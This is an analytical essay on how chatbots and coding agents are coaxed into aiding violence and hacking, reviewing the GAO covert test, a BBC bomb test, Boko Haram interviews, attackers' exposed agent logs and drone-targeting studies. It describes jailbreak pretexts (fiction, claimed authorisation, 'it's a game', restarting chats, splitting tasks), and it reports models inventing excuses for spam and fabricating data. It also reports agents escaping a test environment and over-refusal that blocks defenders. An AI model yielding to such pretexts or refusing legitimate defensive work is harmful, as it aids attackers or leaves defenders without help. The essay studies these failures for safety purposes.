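The CCDH's three-quarters figure is much higher than the 17% that the terrorism benchmark found for openly harmful requests, but the tests differed in several ways. The CCDH's users hinted at their intentions without declaring them, and much of what they asked for, such as a location, is harmless in other circumstances. The models and scoring were also different. One explanation consistent with both tests is that models react much more to a plain statement of harmful intent than to signs from which a person would infer it.

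OpenAI objected to the method, describing it as adversarial tactics designed to bypass existing safeguards, according to the news site SOFX. That description is poor, because the CCDH's testers added warning signs that people trying to get past a safeguard would remove. The objection is sounder when applied to the average. The testers chose the scenarios to expose failures, so the results don't show that three-quarters of real conversations about violence end in help. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* also found the test limited in scope and statistical rigour. The CCDH campaigns for regulation, which gives it a reason to choose hard cases. Many of the answers may also have offered little more than a map or a shop's website does.

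International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that OpenAI and Google pointed to their newer models. This was a better argument, since the testing took place in November and December 2025 and the companies had updated their chatbots by the time the results appeared. Mark Follman, who has covered mass shootings for more than a decade, later tested ChatGPT for *Mother Jones* (Longreads, 2026). He asked about choosing a rifle while referring to school massacres, and found that the recent safeguards still had limits, though one reporter's conversations can't show how often ChatGPT fails.

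Real attackers have more time than any of these testers. According to Finnish court records cited by the CCDH, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT for nearly four months to research a stabbing, then injured three classmates in May 2025. A court convicted him of three attempted murders but found him not criminally responsible because of his mental state, and ordered psychiatric treatment. Account monitoring has many chances to catch such a user over four months. DW also reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia will sue OpenAI over its failure to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who carried out a mass school shooting there in February 2026.

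### What former Boko Haram members described

Tests with invented users can't show whether organised armed groups use pretexts. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked former members of Boko Haram, a Nigeria-based jihadist movement involved in a conflict that has killed about 43,000 people. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of its two rival factions, one of which, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), is aligned with Islamic State. She published her findings in July 2026.

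They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said their groups had used these tools to work on explosive devices, identify captured equipment, plan attacks and review what went wrong afterwards. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed questions up to commanders or to special units, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people each.

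Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that foreign operatives had trained selected commanders. One former commander recalled dozens of members gathered around a big screen while outsiders, whom they called "the white guys", taught them to use chatbots. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and explained how to get around refusals.

One commander told Juelich that users could get past a chatbot's restrictions by saying they needed the details for a film or something similar. Hobbyists were already using this fiction pretext on ChatGPT in 2023. If it failed, the units tried another chatbot, asked their trainers for help or changed accounts. Switching chatbots raises the chance of an answer, much as repeating a prompt does.

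Much of what the groups asked needed no pretext. Chatbots have little reason to refuse questions about vehicle repair or logistics. ADF Magazine reports that ISWAP commanders turned to AI for help jumping over the trenches around military bases, which had held up their attacks. The fighters used motorcycles, and a motocross rider might ask something similar. Better refusal training would do little about such questions, because the danger depends almost entirely on who is asking.

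The former members credited AI with more powerful bombs and with attacks by smaller, better-coordinated units. These are their least certain claims, because a group that has fought for years also learns from experience, and a fighter who saw a bigger explosion may not know whether a chatbot's advice caused it. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the groups' capabilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

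The interviews have other weaknesses. Former fighters may exaggerate their importance, shift responsibility to others, tell a researcher what they think she wants to hear, or misremember which chatbot gave which answer. Those outside the special units often heard the answers only second-hand. Juelich spoke to mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who probably saw more AI use than most members did. Chat records could settle some of these doubts by showing the pretexts and the answers, but the interviews provide only recollections.

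Several things also support taking the accounts seriously. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and about two interviews per person gave her a chance to check what people told her. Members of rival factions described training and special units in similar ways. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, have also seen extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The testimony is good evidence that Boko Haram used chatbots and tried to get around refusals, but weak evidence of how much the group gained.

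Most of the use the former members described dates from 2024, and the latest from mid-2025. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved significantly since then. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Anthropic said that its safeguards are built to refuse requests tied to attack planning and explosives, and OpenAI said that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Both companies' chatbots may well be harder to fool than they were in 2024, but a group that moves between chatbots needs only one to answer. Juelich told the Washington Examiner, referring to companies that care less about safety, "We are only as strong as the weakest one." In the July benchmark, a claim of research still changed the behaviour of many models.

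## Attack plans obtained by US government investigators

Investigators at GAO, the US congressional auditor, collected chatbots' answers themselves in a covert test in spring 2026, whereas Juelich had to rely on what former fighters remembered. Without telling the developers, the investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each to produce a plan for an attack inside the United States. GAO judged the plans feasible in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which it released to the public on 18 November. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, had asked for the study. The study was unusual for GAO, which normally reviews how the government performs its own functions.

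### Two scenarios, four platforms

After talking with experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO replaced the platforms' names with letters in the published results. The investigators tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

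| Platform | Type of plan | Timing the platform suggested |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bombing | Exact date and time |
| B | Bombing | Exact date and time |
| C | Attack on the grid with a drone | None |
| D | Attack on the grid with firearms | Season of the year |

All four plans named specific sites and a major US city. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) described both grid plans as drone attacks, but GAO's table lists one of them as a firearms attack. Each platform generated its plan in less than 12 hours, though GAO cautions that the time could vary with factors such as the topic and the user's experience.

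Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said the agency left the prompts and the attack "recipes" out of its report for safety reasons. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the test or judge how much ingenuity it took. The omission is reasonable, though, because a prompt that worked in April might still work on some model today.

### What the safeguards did

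The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform. GAO reports that platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but its table combines these reactions in a single row. A platform that refused a few questions gets the same mark as one that suspended an account, so it is impossible to tell which safeguards reacted on which platform, or how strongly.

The investigators then got past the safeguards on all four platforms with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". In one of the bombing tests, the platform at first refused to give detailed information about the device but later gave it, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Anthropic's reply to GAO refers to a tester who misrepresents the purpose of a request, which suggests that the investigators relied at least partly on pretexts.

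In GAO's video interview about the test, Walsh recalled discussing more than 300 prompts with one company. Its representatives said that about a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals, and a third to replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh remarked that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", though the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted.

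Those three thirds add up to all the answers, so they don't account for the harmful ones that GAO did get. The fractions may be rough. If 2% of 300 answers were harmful, those six answers could be lost in the rounding but might still be enough for a plan. Or the company may have counted some useful answers as benign because each looked harmless by itself. In that case the count, like a safeguard that checks one message at a time, would miss harm that comes from combining answers.

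Either way, a refusal rate is a poor measure of protection against someone this persistent. It gives every prompt equal weight, whereas an attacker can ignore 200 unhelpful replies and keep the few that help. If all 300 prompts belonged to one test that took less than 12 hours, the investigators sent a prompt at least every two and a half minutes on average. The techniques may have been simple to use, but this was much more work than pasting one paragraph into a chat window. It also meant the company had hundreds of messages in which to spot a pattern through its account monitoring.

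### How GAO checked the plans

A chatbot's plan can sound confident and still fail, so GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander from a major metropolitan fire department about the bombing plans. According to FedScoop, the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

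The investigators also visited sites named in the plans and found mistakes. At one site the roads weren't where the plan showed them, and at another high walls would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still considered the information good enough to plan and carry out an attack. The investigators found the mistakes only by visiting, so a real attacker would have to visit too or risk relying on wrong information. Visiting a substation takes time and may attract attention, and the 12 hours that each platform needed don't include such visits.

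A bomb squad commander can judge whether a set of instructions would produce a working device, but would find it harder to judge whether a beginner could follow them, because experts fill small gaps without noticing. GAO's expert review therefore supports the claim that the plans were sound in outline more strongly than the claim that an untrained user could have carried them out.

### What a single run can establish

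One successful jailbreak is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, and GAO succeeded with each of the four most popular chatbots. These results give first-hand support to the conclusion of GAO's own 2025 overview that no generative AI system is immune to misuse. Walsh concluded that the companies don't fully control the products they run, which is hard to dispute for the models and dates involved.

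How often such an effort would succeed is less certain. If each test had had an even chance of success, all four would have succeeded only about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the average chance was probably at least 50%. That estimate is for a whole test, in which professional investigators kept going for hours and perhaps hundreds of prompts. The success rate of a single prompt must have been far lower if the company's count is roughly right. The estimate also may not apply to someone who gives up after the third refusal.

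The results can't be used to rank the platforms. In its reply, Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and the design of the test supports the objection. Two platforms got one scenario and two got the other, so any difference between Platform A and Platform D, for example, could come from the subject instead of the safeguards. Subject can make a large difference, as in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, where models refused requests about explosives far more often than requests about acquiring firearms. Random assignment kept the investigators from deliberately favouring a company, but two platforms per scenario were too few to even out the differences between platforms. Platform C's failure to suggest a time might reflect better safeguards, a different line of questioning or chance. To separate these explanations, GAO would have had to run both scenarios several times each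 on every platform.

The published letters do not show which company's chatbot did what, so a reader cannot tell whether Claude or Grok produced a bombing plan. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so they can learn more than their customers can from the letters.

### Old information, assembled in hours

GAO concedes that the information in the plans wasn't new, but argues that the platforms combined existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That help matters even though the chatbots revealed no secrets. A person with access to a good library would still have to find the relevant pieces, discard the wrong ones, put the rest in order and fit them to a particular place and date, which is ordinary intellectual work of the kind people pay chatbots to do.

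The disagreement becomes clearer if one adds a time limit to the definition of uplift:

uplift within time T = P(success within T with the model) − P(success within T with other sources only)

In an invented example, a person has a 60% chance of producing a workable plan on paper within a day with a chatbot and a 5% chance without one, an uplift of 55 percentage points. Over six months, the same person's chances might be 70% with the chatbot and 60% without it, which shrinks the uplift to 10 points. GAO and the sceptic could therefore both be right about the same chatbot, because GAO is describing a short T (the time allowed) and the sceptic a long one.

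The main question is whether saving time on the plan makes an attack more likely, and there are reasons to think it does. Weeks of tedious research give an angry person time to calm down, lose interest or mention the idea to someone who reports it. Many people who would never finish such research might finish an evening's conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot can also coach the user, as Hadley argued, and GAO's long exchanges came closer to testing that coaching than his organisation's benchmark did.

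But a plan is only the first part of an attack. The attacker still has to get materials, build or learn to use something dangerous, and avoid being caught. If those steps take months, cutting the planning from three weeks to one day makes little difference to the total time. They are also the steps police are best placed to notice, and a chatbot can't perform them.

GAO has weaker evidence that chatbots saved time than that they produced plans. All four tests used a chatbot, so none measured how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. "Weeks or months" is an estimate, though it may well be a fair one by experienced people. Tech Against Terrorism did compare chatbots' answers with search results, but it compared single answers, not whole plans. GAO could have estimated the time saved much better by giving the same scenarios to a second team without AI.

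The synthesis argument seems right as far as it goes. Organising public information is real help, and a company can't excuse an attack plan by saying that every sentence in it was already online. How much this help raises the risk of an actual attack depends on how many would-be attackers fail at the planning stage, which the test wasn't designed to find out. The benefit is probably greatest for impulsive people working alone, who lack patience and have no one to ask, and smallest for organised groups with their own experts.

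### What the companies replied

GAO's report includes statements from all four developers, who said their products had improved since the test and described continual testing and several layers of security. In the replies quoted by Mascaro, Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

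Anthropic gave the most substantial reply. It didn't deny that persistent testers can obtain harmful answers by giving false reasons for their requests, and said it takes the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. It also argued for layered protection, saying it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can fail and combines them to improve the odds of stopping misuse.

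Layering safeguards is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer this test, because investigators got past whatever layers each platform had running. A stronger argument for the companies is that account monitoring can still lead them to close an account or call the police after the model has provided too much help. GAO's table doesn't show whether that would have happened. It has a place for suspended accounts but none for reports to the authorities, and a suspension would hardly end the threat in these scenarios.

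Google's objection is also fair, and it would apply to nearly any careful audit. About seven months passed between the tests and the public release, and all the companies brought out new models in that time. Some have also made specific changes. On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it would let ChatGPT end chats that fixate on violence and would place new limits on information about weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Those changes were due to start within weeks, and only a new test could show how well they work.

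Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, and has promised that one of its first hearings will deal with the risks of AI. She considers it a question of "when — not if" someone uses AI to carry out a major attack. GAO was more restrained, finding that the technology can be dangerous in its current state and that misuse is a growing risk.

### The bomb built for the BBC

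The BBC ran a narrower test that answers two of the questions GAO left open: whether a chatbot's instructions work when followed, and whether the companies' improvements last. *Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 8 December that the broadcaster had used publicly available jailbreaks to obtain instructions for a pipe bomb from versions of Gemini and Grok. A licensed explosives specialist then built the device and detonated it at a controlled site.

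The BBC's test is stronger evidence of accuracy than an expert's opinion, because an explosion leaves little to interpret. It is no better as evidence of what would happen to an amateur with the same text, because a specialist knows how to handle explosives without being hurt and may correct a vague or faulty step out of habit. The working bomb also didn't prove any uplift, unless the instructions were better than those already in circulation. The test covered only the device, while GAO's bombing plans included a place and a time.

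The BBC obtained the instructions in April, the same month in which GAO ran its tests, according to ABC News. According to Faisal (2026), in *BBC Investigation*, the BBC tried the same techniques again four months later and most of the models refused, which fits the companies' statements that they had improved their products. The companies had apparently blocked the particular techniques that the BBC used in April, but in October FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, got past the safeguards again with similar public techniques. Many models, including versions of Grok and Gemini, gave its researchers detailed information on making a bomb. Edward Yee of FAR.AI called the answers "quite worrying".

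## Hackers who told the model they had permission

Auditors and journalists chose the requests in the GAO and BBC tests, but records of hackers' own requests also exist. Many hackers now use coding agents, programs in which a language model writes software and runs commands on a computer. These agents log what the user typed and what the model did, and in 2026 security researchers obtained logs that attackers had failed to protect. The attackers' usual pretext was that they owned the system or that its owner had approved the work.

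### Logs that attackers left exposed

In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, analysed logs from many attackers' machines. The machines ran Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the coding tool Cursor. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. Talos describes the total only as "a significant corpus", but it gives the size of some cases. The logs include five sessions from a bulk-mail operation and 64 from a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who probed websites. They include only two from a Chinese speaker, but the agent took more than 4,200 actions in those sessions.

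Talos found that most of the time, users simply said the work was allowed and the model went ahead, regardless of the tool. It found no sophisticated tricks. Some users claimed to own the equipment. Others presented a break-in as part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* reports that Google's analysts also saw the competition story. One fraudster wrote the claim of permission into the agent's permanent memory, so that it applied to every later session.

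In the bulk-mail case, the operator of an old social site wanted to email tens of millions of people, using lists that carried other companies' names. The model first responded that these people had never signed up and that the plan was close to phishing. The operator replied in a single sentence that they were former users of the site. The model then dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for the other companies' names, though the operator had offered none.

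Models sometimes refused, but not consistently. The Brazilian Portuguese speaker's agent refused to run one attack on a live website without written authorisation, but in other sessions it attacked sites after the user briefly claimed to own them. Another user asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model began to object as the real targets became clear, but by then it had written the basic tool, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

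OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* followed one attacker in much more depth. He had installed Codex and a stolen copy of Claude Code on someone else's server, and the owner copied his files. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions and documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. He described all his requests as part of an authorised red-team exercise, a simulated attack that an organisation orders against itself. The agents recorded only ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex, and he usually got past them by rewording the request.

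According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, most of the ten refusals came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. No honest tester needs to know that, so the request showed that he was lying about having permission. He still got a list of options that included extortion, though nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything.

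The third set of logs came from Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that left a server open to the internet. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) reported that the security firm Gambit found 28 sessions on the server from April and May. The gang had used Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had told the agent that the hacking was a simulation. The agent refused a handful of times, but the hacker almost always got past a refusal by starting a new conversation and insisting that it was all a test. In one log, the model wrote in its reasoning that the work was legal because it took place in a test environment. Reuters identified six of the victims, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a Scottish agency that inspects helicopter landing sites, but couldn't establish how much the agent had contributed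 to the break-ins.

Each new conversation was also a new attempt, so some of Aur0ra's successes may owe more to persistence than to the story. A larger weakness is that all three samples exist because an attacker was careless. They leave out people who protected or deleted their logs, who are probably more skilled. They also tend to leave out people who met a refusal and gave up before building anything worth putting on a server, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. Nobody can calculate from such logs how often a claim of permission works.

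### The espionage campaign of 2025

Well-resourced attackers had used the same pretext a year earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

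The operators chose the targets and built a framework that passed work to many copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. They also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked ordinary on their own, so no copy of Claude saw the whole plan. Their software didn't look suspicious either, because they relied overwhelmingly on free tools that professional testers use.

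Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. In one example from its report, Claude worked for one to four hours, scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an attack for it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. According to Anthropic's shorter account, people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. The percentage doesn't measure who was in control, since people decided whom to attack, when to move from looking to breaking in, and which data to take.

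The company also first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is far faster than a human hacker could type.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to spend time checking every result, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

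The pretext got the group past refusal training, but it didn't hide the volume of activity. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained. Its staff then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the affected organisations. A genuine security firm would be unlikely to test 30 such organisations at once, including several governments. But account monitoring can detect such a pattern only after some activity has accumulated, and by then the group had already entered a few of the organisations.

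Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for nearly all of this, because the company published no logs from the campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated since December 2025, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the same way of operating as the hackers in this campaign. The company chose those cases because they were notable, and it warns that they aren't typical misuse.

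### The same task with a different owner

Unlike bomb-making, breaking into computers is a legitimate job for thousands of people, who work with the owners' consent. They do most of what a criminal does, because they have to find out whether a network would withstand one. After finding a flaw, they have to prove it is real, often by exploiting it, because many suspected flaws are false alarms. OALABS remarks that often the only difference between a red-team exercise and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report.

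Suppose someone connected to a dental practice's network asks an agent to list the devices on it, such as the printer, computers and front-door camera, and say which still have their factory passwords. If the dentist hired this person to look after the computers, the request is routine. If the person is a stranger in the waiting room, the same list is a guide to breaking in. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the dentist agreed to it, which the agent can't tell from the wording, and the dentist isn't part of the conversation.

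The agent could ask for proof, as models in the Talos logs sometimes did, but most proof would be text, such as a letter of permission, which a stranger can write as easily as the original claim. Public bug bounties are easier to check because the company publishes terms that the agent can read, while private contracts have no such page. A website's owner can show control of the site by posting a code on it, but an intruder who has already taken over the site can do the same.

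Knowing whose account sent a request doesn't establish that the person using it has permission. The attacker in the OALABS case used a web developer's stolen copy of Claude, and Anthropic points out that criminals who use stolen keys hide behind the keys' legitimate owners. Programmes that verify security professionals can make such impersonation harder, but a genuine professional may still lack permission for a particular target.

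Permission also has limits, which a user can cross halfway through a job. One bug hunter in the Talos logs gave the agent a file listing which hosts it could test, which were off limits and which kinds of flaw didn't count. Talos judged this person a legitimate researcher, and the agent helped throughout. The Brazilian Portuguese speaker acknowledged that an address on a shared server didn't belong to the target, but later had the agent try passwords against it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he was robbing. If so, he had permission for only some of his work on those companies' systems.

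Even with the full logs and plenty of time, Talos had difficulty telling whether some users were working for a client or had made one up to persuade the model. A model has to make the same judgment with less information, often in seconds.

### What happened when honest defenders made the claim

The attackers' logs show that models helped after a claim of permission, but not whether they would have helped without it. Tech Against Terrorism made that comparison by sending the same requests with and without a stated research purpose. The closest equivalent for computer security, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), suggests that claiming permission makes models less likely to help.

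Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of requests when students mentioned their permission or defensive role, and 11.6% when they didn't. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a sign of a jailbreak.

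The difference is less certain than it looks. The percentages imply that only about 140 conversations, or 6%, contained such a statement, and students may have included one mainly when a request sounded alarming. To test whether the statements themselves mattered, the researchers removed them from the refused requests and tried again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But retrying only the refused requests cannot raise the rate, and some would probably have been answered on a second try without any change. The study's most striking result, a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a claim of permission with words such as "exploit", seems to rest on only about ten conversations.

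The result is also compatible with what Talos found. Even if claiming permission makes a refusal more likely, the models still answered 78% of the requests that claimed it. A criminal with a whole evening can rephrase a refused request, which a student in the middle of an attack may not have time to do. The models in the attackers' logs were also newer and worked as agents over long sessions, while each student's conversation was a single exchange.

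A model could even have good reason to distrust the claim. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for help with security work and ten of them are attackers. If honest users mention permission as rarely as the students did, and attackers always mention it, as the one in the OALABS case did, then about 60 honest users and ten attackers make the claim:

P(attacker, given the claim) = 10 ÷ (10 + 60) ≈ 14%

If we ignore the claim of permission, the chance that a user is an attacker is 1%. The claim makes that much more likely, but a model that refused everyone who made it would still turn away six honest people for each attacker. The two rates come from one student competition and one criminal, so the true odds could be very different.

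Tests like this one can count refusals and compare wordings, which attackers' logs don't allow. But nobody designed the requests in the logs for a study, and some logs continue to a break-in at a real company. AI companies hold far more such records, but only for the people they catch. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and had banned for computer-security violations between March 2025 and March 2026. An attacker whose story never failed wouldn't be among them. Exposed logs can fill part of that gap, because finding them doesn't depend on the AI company noticing anything. In the OALABS case, the owner of a hijacked server noticed instead.

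Defenders outside competitions meet the same refusals. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this kind of obstacle a "safety penalty" and argues that it favours attackers, who can use unrestricted models.

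OALABS's researchers oppose broader refusals for much the same reason. They expect defenders would lose more than attackers, who could switch to older or less restricted models. That is plausible for the break-ins in these logs, since OALABS thinks such models could probably have carried out the ones it studied. It is less convincing for attacks that only the newest models can manage, because an attacker who was refused would have no equally good substitute.

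## Military target-marking presented as a video game

AI developers have built far fewer safeguards around military targeting than around computer security. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, tested whether models would find people and vehicles to attack in drone and satellite images. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov published on 17 November 2026, reported that models usually complied. Those that first refused nearly always complied when the testers said the task was part of a game.

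The study covered 14 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Jaff and Ozerov argue that safety testers have concentrated on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid little attention to conventional weapons. They wanted to know whether a model would do one narrow job inside an autonomous weapon, a system that finds and attacks targets with little or no human control. Picking out the target is one of the main steps in what soldiers call the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

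### Marking targets in drone images

For the first test, Jaff and Ozerov built a 3D computer scene of an imaginary battlefield in eastern Ukraine. They filled it with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles and soldiers, but also with civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. Almost 200 camera views imitated drones that observe, drop bombs, or fly into a target and explode. An image model then added terrain detail, video interference and a pilot's on-screen display, according to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой*.

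Testers asked each model to draw boxes around the military targets in a picture, and every model did so at least some of the time. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of trials without any pretext. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%. When the testers said the task was part of a video game, Astra's rate rose to 92%, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 36% to 82%. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reported that about half of the 14 models identified targets straight away and almost all did after hearing about the game.

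The video game story was partly true, which complicates the result. The battlefield was a computer scene with invented people, so a model that detected signs of this had some reason to treat it as a game. Safeguards that failed in this scene might still work when the soldiers are real.

The testers also tried real combat footage of an explosive drone flying towards a soldier, apparently just before impact. GPT-6.1 Sol refused at first but located the soldier once the testers mentioned a video game. Opus 5.5 kept marking the soldier until the last frames. These cases show that the pretext can work on real footage, but Antipov describes them as individual examples, so they don't show whether it works as often as it did on the artificial scenes.

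### What the percentages count

A trial counted towards these percentages if the model marked anything, including lawful targets. Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers and armoured vehicles are generally lawful targets. Civilians, medics, ambulances, and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are generally protected. A trial in which Astra marked only a tank counts the same as one in which it marked a medic, so the 92% figure doesn't show how often Astra marked civilians.

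Models marked protected people, and Vals AI says they did so often. Opus 5.5 sometimes marked several protected people or vehicles in one image. Judging how serious this is requires a separate rate for protected targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in a simulated crisis, calculated separate rates for civilian targets and for targets with both civilian and military uses. It also measured the models' tolerance for civilian harm. Similar measures for the drone images could show whether the game story made models less careful about whom they marked, or only more willing to mark anyone.

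The 71% and the 92% also combine two things, whether the model answers and whether it finds something to mark. Let a be the chance that it answers and m the chance that it marks at least one target when it does:

P(at least one mark) = a × m

If the game story changes only a, the model's willingness, then Astra's m must be at least 92%, because a can't exceed 100%. Without the story, a × m was 6%, so a would have been between 6% and about 6.5%, and Astra would have refused about 94% of the time. By the same reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 would have refused between 56% and 64% of the time.

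That assumption could be wrong. The aim of many games is to find enemies, so a model that accepts the story may mark a doubtful shape that it would leave out of a real picture. Part of the increase would then come from m. This can't be the main explanation for Astra, because the battlefield was full of soldiers and armoured vehicles, and a model that answered most requests would almost certainly have marked something in more than 6% of trials.

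### Reporting people and then seeing the strike

The second test began with a more innocent question. As a drone surveyed a series of locations, a model looked at its pictures and reported whether anyone was visible. Whenever the model reported a person, the testers simulated a strike and showed it the resulting damage, bodies and wounded people. In one version, the model also chose where the drone would go next.

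A rescue team looking for flood survivors would ask the same question, so a model has no good reason to refuse at the start. It has to infer from the later pictures that its reports are leading to attacks. This resembles gradual escalation, except that the request stays the same while its consequences become clearer.

Most models continued after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and received an aftermath image after 20 of its reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted in its reasoning that one picture seemed to show casualties, but added "that's fine, just report". Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, noted people lying on the ground and told itself not to "overthink safety". These notes show that the two models hadn't missed the bodies, but don't prove that either connected them with its own reports, since a drone over a battlefield might film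 casualties anyway.

In one sequence, Opus 5.5 did connect its reports to the strikes that followed, but only after eight reports had led to strikes. It then refused to find more people for attacks. By that point, the simulated victims included civilians, children, people in press or aid workers' vests, and a soldier who was surrendering. One strike after a report could be a coincidence, but a human lookout would probably have started asking questions by the third or fourth.

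In one scenario with realistic pictures, Opus 5.5 refused to continue in about 90% of sequences. The testers then restyled the pictures to look like a computer game, while keeping the details needed to recognise people and objects, and the refusal rate fell to about 20%. Because the pretext was in the pictures, a safeguard that checks only the user's text would miss it.

Vals AI describes this as making the models think that they were in a game. Pictures can also affect refusals in less obvious ways. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmless and harmful requests sent to open models that can process images. This alone clearly changed the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The refusal threshold is how harmful a request has to seem before the model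 declines it. A blank image contains no story for a model to believe, so a change in refusals doesn't prove a change in what the model takes to be real.

The game story is still the likelier explanation for most of the drop in Opus 5.5's refusals, because both versions of the test included pictures, the drop was large, and other models complied when the testers described a game in words. But the restyled pictures may also have made the injuries look less real, which could reduce refusals even if the model didn't treat the scene as a game. Testers could check this by restyling the same pictures as something else, such as watercolour paintings. If refusals fell just as far, the game story would explain little of the drop.

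### The school in Minab

In the third test, Vals AI gave the models real satellite images from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark and rank targets. The images showed a military complex in the Iranian city of Minab and the elementary school beside it. On 28 February 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American strike hit the school and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. According to Antipov, a fence had already separated the school from the complex for several years when the images were taken, and the more detailed images showed children on a playground.

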